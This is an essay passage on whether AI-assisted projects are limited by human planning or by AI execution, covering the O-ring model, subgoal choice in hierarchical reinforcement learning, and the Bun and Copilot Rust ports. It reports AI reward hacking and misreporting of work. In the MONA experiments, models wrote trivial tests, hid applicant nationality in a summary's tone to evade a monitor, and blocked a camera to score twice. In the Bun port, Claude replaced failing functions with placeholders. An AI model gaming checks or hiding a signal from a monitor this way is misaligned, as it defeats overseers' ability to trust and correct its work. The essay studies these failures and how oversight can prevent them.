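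These human steps include much besides planning. Code review, which has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic, is partly a check on execution. Firms can also move people to the slow steps, so those steps may not remain the limit. Another finding is more relevant to choosing what to build. The number of new apps rose in most of the marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps never attracted even a modest audience. Developers may be building more things that few people want, though good apps may also need longer to attract users.

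A firm that wants to remove the bottleneck may give AI some decisions that people still make better. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026), the cheapest arrangement can give AI a step at which people have the advantage, because AI already does the neighbouring steps. Choosing the next subgoal is an obvious candidate because it comes between two pieces of execution.

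### When the qualities of the steps multiply

Amdahl's law is about time. The model in Kremer (1993), *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, is about quality, and takes its name from the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each step has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives the step on average. Output is proportional to the product of all the qualities,

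q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

so one bad step spoils the good work in the others.

Suppose a plan preserves 50% of the possible value and each of the nine execution steps that follow preserves 90%. The result is worth 19 points out of 100. A better planner, whose plan preserves 90%, would raise it to 35. AI workers who preserve 99% at each step would raise it to 46, so the work is execution-bound. With those workers in place, perfect execution would add only 4 more points, while the better planner would raise the result from 46 to 82. The work is now planning-bound, and the gain from better planning has more than doubled, even though the original plan hasn't changed.

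Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can spend the time they save on the steps they still do. If the hospital's manager no longer has to chase programmers, she can find out why patients miss appointments. Her plan may then improve at the same time as a good plan becomes more valuable.

Kremer also considers work in which people catch each mistake as it happens. Late mistakes then do the most damage, because they ruin work that others have already done. Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he did the face and hands himself. A bad plan is an early mistake, but if nobody catches it, all the later work goes into the wrong product.

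The quality of a plan and the quality of its execution don't always multiply. Sometimes good execution can make up for a poor plan, as a well-run plant partly did for a badly designed coffee maker. In those cases, cheap and excellent workers make planning less important.

In Kremer's model, a firm also can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones, but this limit applies only within a single chain of production. If whole chains are cheap, the firm can run many of them and keep the best result.

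### Trying plans instead of predicting them

Suppose a firm has 100 possible plans, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the firm tries n plans at random and keeps the best, the best one's average value is

n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

where φ(x) is the height of the curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a plan is worth less than x. Any of the n plans may turn out best, and the other n − 1 then have to fall below it. This is a special case of a formula in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022). For all 100 plans the answer is about 2.5, half the average distance between the best and the worst, which is 5.015 in the table in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*.

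Now suppose the firm can afford to carry out only one plan, and a planner chooses it. Her forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, where 1 would be perfect foresight and 0 would be none. In units of standard deviations, a plan is then worth half of its forecast on average. The highest of her 100 forecasts will be about 2.5, so the plan she chooses will be worth about 1.25. Someone with no foresight who tries six plans at random and keeps the best will do just as well, with an average of 1.27. Better planners are much harder to replace:

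| Correlation of forecasts with true value | Average value of the chosen plan | Random trials needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | about 50 |

The firm can also combine the two methods. If the planner with a correlation of 0.5 picks her six most promising plans and the firm tries them all, the best will be worth about 2.1. Her foresight is worth 1.25 when the firm can try one plan, about 0.8 when it can try six, and nothing when it can try all 100. Cheap execution makes her foresight less valuable here, whereas it made good judgement more valuable in the models of Kremer and of Agrawal and colleagues. Which effect occurs depends largely on whether people can tell afterwards which plan was best.

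The calculation assumes that trials accurately reveal a plan's true value. If the result of a trial has only a 0.5 correlation with that value, six random trials yield about 0.63, and the firm would have to try all 100 plans to match the planner. Scannell and Bosley make a similar point about drug screening, where a more valid test can be worth more than screening many more compounds. Grading flaws that let a bad plan score well are worse than random errors, because the best-looking of 100 plans may then be the one the grader overrates most.

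Trials also have to be cheap, since the returns diminish quickly. Going from 10 trials to 100 raises the average value of the best plan from 1.54 to 2.51 standard deviations, so the 90 extra trials are worth running only if each costs less than about a hundredth of a standard deviation. The grades have to arrive soon too. An online shop can test a new order of search results in a week, but a company that tried six drug targets one after another might need decades.

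Trying several plans and keeping the best also requires that the failures be reversible. The worst of six random plans is on average 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, as far below it as the best is above. The shop can delete its failed attempts, but a surgeon who tries six ways of operating on six patients can't undo the harm done by the worse ones.

Even with good grading, trials can only find the best of the plans that someone has proposed. For example, testing a hundred versions of the booking screen would not have made the eye clinic's letters arrive on time.

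Trying many plans also weakens the safety case for human planning, which relied on a person having a reason to approve each step beforehand. If AI systems carry out many versions of a whole project and the hospital keeps the one with the best attendance figures, it is choosing the plan by those figures and is more likely to keep a version that improves them through a hidden scheme. The manager can reduce this risk by comparing alternatives for one small subgoal at a time, but she won't learn from such short trials which subgoals help later.

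## What a badly chosen subgoal costs

A worker can achieve a subgoal perfectly and still leave the whole project worse off. Suppose a robot has to reach a charging point in the next room, and there are two doors. The near door is 3 steps away, and the charging point is 10 steps beyond it. The far door is 6 steps away, and the charging point is 2 steps beyond it. If the planner asks the robot to leave the room as quickly as possible, a robot that does this perfectly takes the near door and walks 13 steps instead of the 8 it would have walked through the far door.

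The same thing could happen with the hospital's calendar, measured in days instead of steps. A database layout that suits only the eye clinic takes 3 days to build and another 10 to extend to the other clinics later. A general layout takes 6 days to build and another 2 to extend. An AI system whose score depends on finishing the calendar quickly will choose the eye clinic layout, however good it is at programming.

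The distinction comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where a programmer divides a task into subtasks and a system learns each one. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) calls a solution recursively optimal if it does each subtask as well as possible, judged on that subtask alone and given how it does any smaller subtasks inside it. A hierarchically optimal solution is the best one the programmer's division allows. The 13-step route is recursively optimal and the 8-step route is hierarchically optimal. Dietterich's example is also a room with two doors, one 2 steps from the goal and the other 6. A robot that starts slightly nearer the worse door wastes up to 3 steps.

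Even a hierarchically optimal solution can be poor, because the division into subtasks may rule out the best route. Suppose a hatch in the wall leads to the charging point in 4 steps, but the planner overlooks it and makes the first subtask "go out by a door". The robot then needs at least 8 steps, 4 more than necessary, and if the planner also asks for speed, that adds another 5. The eye clinic's manager also overlooked a better option. However the calendar and booking screen were built, they would not have made the letters arrive on time.

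Dietterich also found it easy to define the end of a subtask wrongly. Suppose the robot can walk back into the first room, and the planner counts the second subtask as finished when the robot either reaches its goal or leaves the second room. From most places in the second room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room. Its subtask there is to leave again, so it never reaches the goal even though it does every subtask perfectly.

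### When one subtask affects the next

Two subtasks are coupled if the way a worker finishes one changes how much work the next one takes or what it achieves. In the robot's case, the coupling is 8 steps, because the near door leaves 8 more steps to do afterward than the other door. Taking the near door saves 3 steps at first, so hurrying adds 8 − 3 = 5 steps overall. If the coupling were 3 steps or less, hurrying would do no harm. If it were 30, hurrying would add 27 steps, although the subtask itself takes only 3. A small subgoal can therefore do a lot of harm if later work depends on how the worker reaches it.

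Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, looked for properties of a task that limit the loss from planning only a short way ahead. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) restate a limit from that work. It depends on how much the choice of action can change which situation comes next, and on how much those situations differ in value. If either is zero, short-sighted planning loses nothing. For example, a website that recommends products can treat each recommendation separately if today's doesn't affect how well tomorrow's will do.

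A port of an old program probably has little coupling of this kind, because the old program already fixes how each part must behave towards the others. A programmer working on one file therefore has few ways to make the next file harder to write. A new program has more coupling, because the first part a worker builds can restrict all the later ones.

### What a better subgoal can repair

The planner could name the door. Dietterich points out that the conflict disappears when a subtask can end in only one way, and that earlier researchers had not noticed it because they mostly studied such subtasks. But the planner then has to know which door is better, and if she names the wrong one, the robot can't correct her.

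She could instead tell the robot how many steps remain after each door and ask it to minimise the total. It would compare 3 + 10 with 6 + 2 and take the far door. Dietterich shows that if the programmer guesses these remaining values correctly, the recursively optimal solution is also hierarchically optimal. Rough guesses are enough in this example. The robot chooses correctly as long as the planner estimates that the near door leaves over 3 more steps than the far door, so she can underestimate the true difference of 8 by more than half.

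*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another remedy, which is to let the subtask take account of relevant features of the wider situation. The manager might tell the AI system that other clinics will use the calendar next year. But a system scored only on speed would still have no reason to prepare for those clinics, so the manager also has to include their needs in the score.

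Richer subgoals are harder to reuse, and they require estimates of how much effort the later steps will take. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because it lets a system learn a subtask without knowing what it is for, then reuse the result elsewhere. For the estimates, Dietterich describes a procedure by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves the whole task, corrects the guesses using the effort the later steps actually took, and repeats. It eventually finds the hierarchically optimal solution, but it may take as long as solving the task without dividing it. A hospital that builds only one calendar can't use this procedure, because it requires solving the whole task repeatedly.

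### Adding an overseer's judgement to the score

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gets the remaining costs from an overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, designed it to stop AI systems from learning schemes that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds later scores to r₁, the score on the present step. MONA ignores the later scores and looks for the action that maximises

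r₁ + A₁

where A₁ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. If each door counts as one step, the near door has r₁ = −3 and, if the overseer judges correctly, A₁ = −10. The far door has −6 and −2. The totals are −13 and −8, so even a completely short-sighted robot takes the far door.

Ordinary training with γ = 1 would arrive at the same two totals by letting the robot walk on and counting its steps, whereas the overseer gives her estimate without seeing what happens. This difference matters if the robot can cheat, for example by jamming the step counter beside the near door. Ordinary training would reinforce that route because it scores well, but MONA would reinforce it only if the overseer thought in advance that going there was a good idea.

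Farquhar and colleagues prove a result about these incentives using a diagram with arrows from actions to situations and from situations to scores. A system has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a score it is being trained to maximise. Ordinary training creates such paths through every later situation and score, whereas MONA leaves only those through the present situation, score and approval. The system therefore gains nothing by preparing a trick for a later step, even if it is able to perform one. It still gains by persuading the overseer that an action is promising. It may also stumble on the first half of a trick, or have a tendency to cheat that did not come from this training.

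Two further results concern the quality of the plan. If the approval always equals what the best possible continuation would achieve, MONA finds the best solution to the whole task. If it equals what a particular expert would achieve by carrying on from there, MONA does at least as well as that expert, because the system improves on each of the expert's choices by one step. The second result means that a human planner with a good worker never does worse than the human alone, provided that she knows exactly how well she would do from every situation. The eye clinic's manager, who thought that her booking screen would work, did not know this.

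### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three small environments, giving both methods the same scores. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model by Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, Gemini had learned to write one trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned a lower score in training but did better on hidden tests of good quality.

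In the second environment, the model first summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers arranged the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's finances 70% of the time and their nationality every time. A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher. It never mentioned nationality, which a monitor would have penalised, but it described English applicants in a more doubtful tone than Welsh ones and then based its decisions on that tone. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching the applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

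The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in. The agent earns a point for each box, so it can score twice if it first blocks the camera's view with one of the boxes. The agent learned to do this under ordinary training, but with MONA it learned to push in a single box.

In all three cases the researchers already knew what good work looked like: varied tests, a decision on the applicant's finances, one box in the hole. The overseer's plan was as good as any the system could have found, so the planning gap was close to zero by design. The experiments are good evidence that MONA stops a multi-step trick, but they show little about how much worse the results would be under MONA when the system could plan better than the person.

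### When the overseer sees less

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers could vary the quality of the overseer's foresight. They calculated how much every situation was worth to an agent that behaves as intended, added random errors of different sizes, and used the result as the overseer's approval. They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from one step (MONA) to the whole game.

When the approval was accurate, the agent needed to optimise only one step ahead. As the errors in the approval grew, it had to optimise further ahead to do the task, which made it learn to block the camera more often. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good results without blocking. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon, but it blocked the camera less than it did with very inaccurate approval. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and therefore more steps,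 the agent could optimise further ahead without learning to block it.

These results suggest that an overseer can be wrong fairly often without ruining the work, much as the planner in the two-door example could underestimate the difference between the doors. But the errors in the experiment were random, so they were as likely to favour a good move as a bad one. A person's errors often lean in one direction. For example, a manager who never thinks about the post will undervalue every step towards it.

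The overseer's estimate has to be a prediction, because improving it by checking it against results would give up part of the protection. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a fixed copy of a model decide from each summary and using the outcome as the approval. The model in training soon relearned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to the tone.

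*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) looks at overseers that have to learn what to approve of. In data released by the original researchers, ordinary training led to cheating in 91.5% of games and MONA led to it in none, which confirms the published contrast without repeating the training. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple programs trained on examples to tell intended behaviour from cheating. The best program also prevented all cheating, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval.

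The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run, so the result is weak evidence that an imperfect overseer does this much harm. An agent that fails at nearly everything also has little chance to cheat. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task or learned to cheat, and the experiment can't show which.

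### Move 37

A system trained with MONA won't learn strategies that its overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, "almost by definition", it will earn a lower score than a system with ordinary training.

The MONA paper gives the example of move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised only afterwards that it was brilliant. Under MONA, an overseer doesn't have to invent such a move. She only has to recognise that it is promising when the system proposes it. Experts watching the game didn't recognise this, so they would have given the move a low approval and the system would have learned not to play it.

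Go has a perfect score because its rules determine who has won. An unexpected strategy that wins at Go is therefore good, and rejecting it is a pure loss. In the programming environment, the score was faulty and the strategy that MONA rejected was worthless. How much is lost by using MONA therefore depends on how reliable the score is, as well as on how well the overseer plans. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, whose cheating people could still mostly detect and correct.

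They also suggest ways to get better foresight than one person has. Training can wait for an answer, so the overseer could commission a research team to assess an action, or open a prediction market, where people bet on how well the action will turn out. This would narrow the planning gap without showing anyone the actual outcome. But traders in the loan example might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so drive up the approval for cheating.

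### How far ahead a planner has to look

A planner doesn't always need much foresight. Suppose the planner in the two-door example weights the walking in the next room by γ. The near door then scores −3 − 10γ and the far door −6 − 2γ, so the far door wins whenever γ is above 3/8. Someone who cares about the next room half as much as this one therefore makes the same choice as someone who weighs them equally. Lefebvre and Durand use the term "Blackwell discount factor" for a value of γ beyond which the best plan no longer changes. Many tasks need more foresight than this one, and researchers have tried to measure how much.

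Looking further ahead can even make a plan worse when the planner has to estimate from limited data how a task works. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, using 1,000 randomly generated tasks, each with ten situations and two possible actions. The planner learned from between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The plans that did best in the real task often came from a horizon shorter than the true one, and the best horizon grew longer as the data increased.

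The explanation is overfitting, in which a planner mistakes accidents in the data for facts about the task. If only the next reward counts, the same plan is best whatever the planner believes about what follows. As later rewards gain weight, more plans could be best under some belief, so mistaken beliefs can lead the planner to more wrong plans. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues prove a two-part upper limit on the loss. One part shrinks as the planning horizon approaches the true one. The other grows at least with the square of the planning horizon, so planning 100 steps ahead instead of 10 makes it at least a hundred times as large, while quadrupling the data only halves it.

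So a manager who knows little about why patients miss appointments may do better to choose a modest next step than to draw up a five-year programme. This is a point in favour of small subgoals set by people. It also suggests that a better-informed planner would gain the most from planning further ahead, because good information makes long-range plans useful.

*Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) refined the idea with a method that chooses a separate horizon for each situation, depending on how inaccurate the planner's model is there. The method learned considerably more efficiently than the ones the researchers compared it with. Lefebvre and Durand extended the analysis to planners that see only part of the situation, as most people do, and found that short horizons may be especially useful to them.

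Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, approached the question through a very simple way of learning. At each step, the learner tries every possible sequence of k actions, finishes each one m times by acting at random, and then takes the first action of the sequence with the best average. With A possible actions at each step, the effective horizon is

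H = k + log_A m

for whichever k and m find the best solution most cheaply. For a task of T steps, the learner needs T²Aᴴ steps of practice. Suppose there are 3 actions, looking one action ahead is enough, and each option needs 81 random finishes. Since 81 is 3⁴, the effective horizon is 1 + 4 = 5, and a task of 50 steps takes about 600,000 steps of practice. If the learner had to try every sequence of 50 actions, it could need about 10²⁵.

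Laidlaw and colleagues tested the measure on 155 video games and grid puzzles. In about two thirds of them, the action that led to the best results under random play was always the best action under perfect play. The effective horizon also predicted how much practice two standard learning methods would need, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.74. A formula based on the full length of the task had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.15.

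The effective horizon can be short even when results take a long time to arrive. Suppose every good action adds to a prize that arrives only at the end. A good first action still raises the average prize under random play, so the learner hardly needs to look ahead. If only one exact sequence of actions wins anything, random play almost never finds it, and the effective horizon is about as long as the task. It is therefore useful to ask whether a good start to a project would show even if mediocre workers finished it. The hospital could, for instance, give each of the two calendar layouts to a team of ordinary programmers and see which team extends its layout sooner.

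This remains an analogy, because calculating the effective horizon requires a table of every situation in the task and what each action leads to, and nobody can write one for a hospital. Laidlaw and colleagues also left out tasks that involve chance. Current AI workers don't start from random behaviour, though the measure still worked when the researchers replaced random play with behaviour a system had already learned. If a planner chose subgoals by letting AI workers finish the job several times, she would be using outcomes as approval, which is how cheating returned in the loan experiment.

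### How well people choose subgoals

People seem to choose subgoals sensibly in small puzzles. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) had 806 people find their way around networks of eight locations. Each person learned one of 30 networks and usually saw only the links from their current location. Their routes averaged 36% longer than necessary in the first half of practice and 20% longer in the second. In that second half, 79% of the routes were the shortest possible, so the excess came from the remaining fifth, which must have been roughly twice as long as necessary.

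The researchers then asked participants which location they would use as a subgoal on various journeys. Those who chose subgoals more often had tended to take shorter routes (the correlation between choosing subgoals and route length was −0.29). People who understood the network better may have both found shorter routes and thought more about subgoals, so this doesn't prove that the subgoals helped. The researchers had also excluded people who navigated very badly.

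Correa and colleagues propose that people choose subgoals by balancing the length of a route against the effort of planning it. Someone walking from work to the post office might go by way of a familiar café because the two halves are easier to think about than the whole. The researchers calculated what this theory and several others predict for all 11,117 possible connected networks of eight locations. Their theory fitted the participants' choices best among those that derive subgoals from some purpose they serve. A simple rule, choosing the location that lies on the most shortest routes, fitted even better. The rule usually picks similar places to the theory, so people may be using something like it as a mental shortcut.

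If the theory is right, people choose subgoals partly to save themselves effort. When a person directs an AI worker that can easily plan the whole route, the AI gains nothing from the café but still has to walk there. The person may have good reason to insist on the café, because she can check the work at a place she knows, but the detour is then part of the work that supervision requires.

Saving effort could also lead a planner to the wrong subgoal. Suppose she stops considering a route as soon as its first part looks long. She would reject the far door because it is 6 steps away and never notice that only 2 steps remain after it.

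The experiment by Correa and colleagues provides little evidence about large projects. Participants could learn a network of eight locations in a quarter of an hour, and they practised on the same one dozens of times. The researchers told them where to go and suggested that subgoals might help. A poor subgoal added a few key presses, and participants could see within seconds that they had gone the wrong way. The manager of a hospital project has to choose the goal herself, gets one attempt and hears about the result months later. She may also not know all the possible steps, whereas the participants had no unknown locations to discover.

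## Engineering, surgery and flying: work with settled aims

Engineers, surgeons and pilots usually start work with the aim already settled. A rewritten program has to do what the old one did, a surgeon has to take out a gallbladder, and a pilot has to land at a particular airport. If the aim leaves little to choose, a better plan can't add much, so the work should be execution-bound. This is easiest to test in software, because people already direct AI workers there on a large scale and the workers leave a record of what they did.

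### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds of instruction and response. Claude responded to each instruction with around ten actions, such as reading a file, changing code or running a command.

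A Claude model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and classified each as planning or execution. Planning covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution covered things like which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. The model then attributed each decision to the person or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

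So most people kept most of the planning, although they didn't have to. When Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions in a session, the person had in effect handed over a larger subgoal, and Claude took about 16 actions per instruction. When the person made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per instruction. Anthropic left out automated runs, in which a program calls Claude Code with no one conversing with it, so the human share of planning across all uses is probably lower than 70%.

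Who makes a decision doesn't determine how much it matters, for the same reason that the time spent on planning doesn't. A person might make 70% of the planning decisions and still add little, if anyone else would have decided the same way. Measuring how much a person's decisions matter requires comparing the results of people who direct the work well with those of people who direct it badly.

### How much good direction adds

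Anthropic also made this comparison, using the model to rate each person's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The ratings were based on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language rates as a beginner.

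A session was a "verified success" if the model classified the person's goal as achieved and the transcript contained at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved work or the person's own confirmation. To keep experts from looking better just because they choose different tasks, Anthropic compared sessions that matched on kind of work, estimated price, subject, month and whether the person worked in software.

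| | Novice | Intermediate and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Going from novice to intermediate raised verified success by at least 13 percentage points, and going beyond intermediate raised it by at most 5 more. On the looser measures, there is almost no difference above intermediate. Most of the gain therefore comes from reaching basic competence, and a hospital manager who knows how outpatient booking works might direct the work almost as well as an expert on it.

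Expertise mattered a little more once something had gone wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, verified success rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without any code written, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The real difference may be larger, since the experts' troubled sessions were worth about twice as much on average and were probably harder.

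Skill at programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. Managers did slightly better than software engineers. This resembles the narrowing that Agrawal and colleagues expect from better tools.

Part of the gap between novices and the rest may come from the way Anthropic measured it. Anthropic used a model to infer both expertise and success from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert, and the passing tests also count as hard evidence of success. Someone whose session is going badly may receive more corrections from Claude and so look like a novice. The first problem can't explain the whole gap, because the gap is 14 points or more for partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence. The second problem might affect both measures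 of success.

A more serious limit is that Anthropic could not see what happened after a session ended, including whether anyone used the code. The model compared each result with the person's goal. If the eye clinic's manager had asked Claude Code for her booking screen, tested the screen and thanked Claude, the session would have counted as a verified success, but the letters would still have arrived late. An expert's main advantage over an intermediate may be that she asks for something more useful, which these measures can't detect.

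The figures are good evidence that once someone has chosen what to build, a working knowledge of the field is nearly enough to direct the work. They are weaker evidence that the work is execution-bound, because Anthropic did not test the same people with better and worse models. Success rates rose over the seven months, both for software workers and for others. Better models may have caused this, but people may also have become more practised.

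Experts also delegated more work at a time. Each of their instructions led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for novices. A safety arrangement that relies on small subgoals would take away some of this advantage, since the people who direct AI systems best seem to set larger ones.

### Rewriting a program that already works

A port should be as execution-bound as software gets. Two very large ports in 2026 show what was left for people to decide.

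Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web, outside a browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig. In May 2026 he used Claude to port all 535,496 lines to Rust, as he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). The port took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once, and would have cost about $165,000 at the public price. He thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner.

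Sumner decided to port the program and chose the language. After that, he saw only "two big questions" and called everything else tactics. The first was whether to replace the program all at once or piece by piece. He chose all at once, because joining new pieces to old ones requires temporary code. The second was how closely to follow the original. He chose a version that looked like a line-by-line translation, so that his team could still maintain it. He then spent three hours talking with Claude about how to translate the usual patterns, and most of the 11 days reading output and correcting the instructions.

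Those corrections were also planning. At one point Sumner wanted every part of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Claude met this subgoal by replacing functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which is the same failure as the robot leaving by the nearer door. Sumner noticed the long comments in which Claude justified its workarounds and told the reviewing copies to reject any code that needed such a comment, and a few hours later the problem was gone.

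Sumner could correct a poor plan just as easily when the fault was in his own preparation. Rust doesn't allow the large parts of a program to depend on one another in a circle, and his attempt to untangle Bun beforehand had not gone far enough. Untangling it properly exposed about 16,000 errors. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Claude fixed them in about 12 hours, partly while Sumner's team slept.

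Bun's existing tests made more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the new version only after all of them had passed on every type of computer that Bun supports. He knows of 19 faults that the port introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one case, the plan was fine but Claude made a mistake in executing it. Claude copied a line that checks a result and also updates a list of files. Rust removes such checks from the finished program, so the list stopped updating.

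The second port moved the Copilot agent runtime, the program that runs sessions and tools for GitHub's AI coding assistant, from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, led the work. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, reports that the port took about 14.5 weeks and that no human read all of the new code. According to Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, the AI work cost around $120,000 and the port took roughly three weeks of Toub's time. His colleagues connected the new runtime to other software and reviewed the changes.

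GitHub made the opposite choice on the question that Sumner considered first. Its engineers replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 bundles of changes, which people reviewed and automatic tests checked. Both ports worked, as one would expect if the plan makes little difference to a port, but two cases can't establish that. The projects had different needs, each planner knew the field well, and companies are less likely to publish long accounts of ports that failed.

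The two ports also had unusually good conditions. Gergely thinks anyone repeating Sumner's success would need a motivated engineer who knows the program very well and a test suite so thorough that passing it means the program works. Engineer's Codex warns that AI agents miss an old program's hidden behaviour. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (2026), the engineer Addy Osmani writes that when a program is older than the team that maintains it, the rules that matter may exist only in other departments' expectations, and an unsupervised agent can produce something that "works" but has the wrong design. Where the old program and its tests don't settle the aim, somebody has to do more planning to find out what it is.

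### Slips and mistakes

Sumner ported Bun from Zig to Rust because of its bugs. Many of the bugs he lists are small oversights, such as memory that the program never released or released twice. Most of them would be classed as execution errors, but Sumner addressed them by changing the plan. In ordinary Rust, the compiler rejects many of these errors or cleans up the memory automatically. After each version had built the same test project 2,000 times, the last Zig version was using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version 0.6. Part of the difference came from improvements his team had made to its tool for finding leaks.

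It is unclear whether the original fault lay in planning or execution. Sumner says he doesn't blame Zig, since other people using it don't have these bugs. Zig's creator, in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), remembers the younger Sumner as someone who jumped into problems he was not yet equipped to solve. On that view, a more careful programmer could have kept both the language and the plan. A better plan or better execution might have prevented the same bugs, so blaming each bug on only one of them understates how much the other could have helped.

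Medicine and aviation have sorted errors in this way for decades, mostly with ideas from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human Error* (1990) he distinguished slips from mistakes. In a slip, the person carries out a sound plan wrongly, as when a driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan was wrong, as when a driver brakes hard on ice, believing this will stop the car sooner. Reason also described lapses, in which someone forgets part of a sound plan.

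Reason's distinction between slips and mistakes compares what one person intends with what that person does. It resembles the distinction between execution and planning, but involves no handover of work. A surgeon who picks the wrong way to close a wound makes a mistake in Reason's sense, but for the hospital that assigned the operation, the same error is a failure of execution.

The reverse can also happen. In 1995 the crew of an American Airlines jet was descending towards Cali, in Colombia, and wanted to fly to a radio beacon called Rozo. They typed "R" into the flight computer and accepted the first beacon on its list, which was a different one near Bogotá. The autopilot turned towards it as instructed. By the time the crew had turned back, the aircraft was among mountains, and it hit one, killing 159 people. Choosing the wrong line from a list is a slip, but the autopilot was the worker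 here, and it correctly carried out the bad subgoal it was given.

Surgeons' errors are hard to sort for a related reason. In a 2019 study of adverse events after operations at three US hospitals, James Suliburk and colleagues found human error in somewhat more than half of the events. About half of the individual failings they identified were cognitive. But "cognitive" covers failures of attention and recognition during an operation as well as poor decisions before it, so the figure doesn't show how much of the harm better plans would prevent.

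Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell built on Reason's work to classify errors in aviation. Their scheme separates skill-based errors, such as losing control in a crosswind, from decision errors, such as flying on into bad weather, and has further categories for misperceptions and deliberate rule-breaking. When they applied it to American accident reports, skill-based errors were the most common kind in both commercial and private flying. This fits the view that flying is mostly execution-bound. The scheme also has levels for supervisors and the organisation, where much of the planning happens. Investigators trace far fewer accidents to those levels, possibly because crash reports describe the cockpit in more detail than the head office.

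### Why a share of errors is not a share of value

Even a perfect classification of errors would not show whether better planning or better execution would help more. Suppose surgeons at a hospital perform 1,000 operations and injure 50 patients, 40 through slips and 10 because someone chose the wrong operation. Execution then accounts for 80% of the injuries. Suppose also that 200 of the 1,000 patients would have recovered just as well without surgery, but nobody recorded their operations as errors because nothing went wrong during them.

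A better surgeon who halves the slips prevents 20 injuries, while a better planner who halves the wrong choices prevents 5. If the planner also spots half of the needless operations, she spares 100 patients surgery, including 4 who would have suffered a slip at the usual rate. In total, she prevents 9 injuries and 100 needless operations. This is worth more than the surgeon's improvement if a needless operation is more than about a ninth as bad as an injury, even though planning accounts for only a fifth of the recorded harm.

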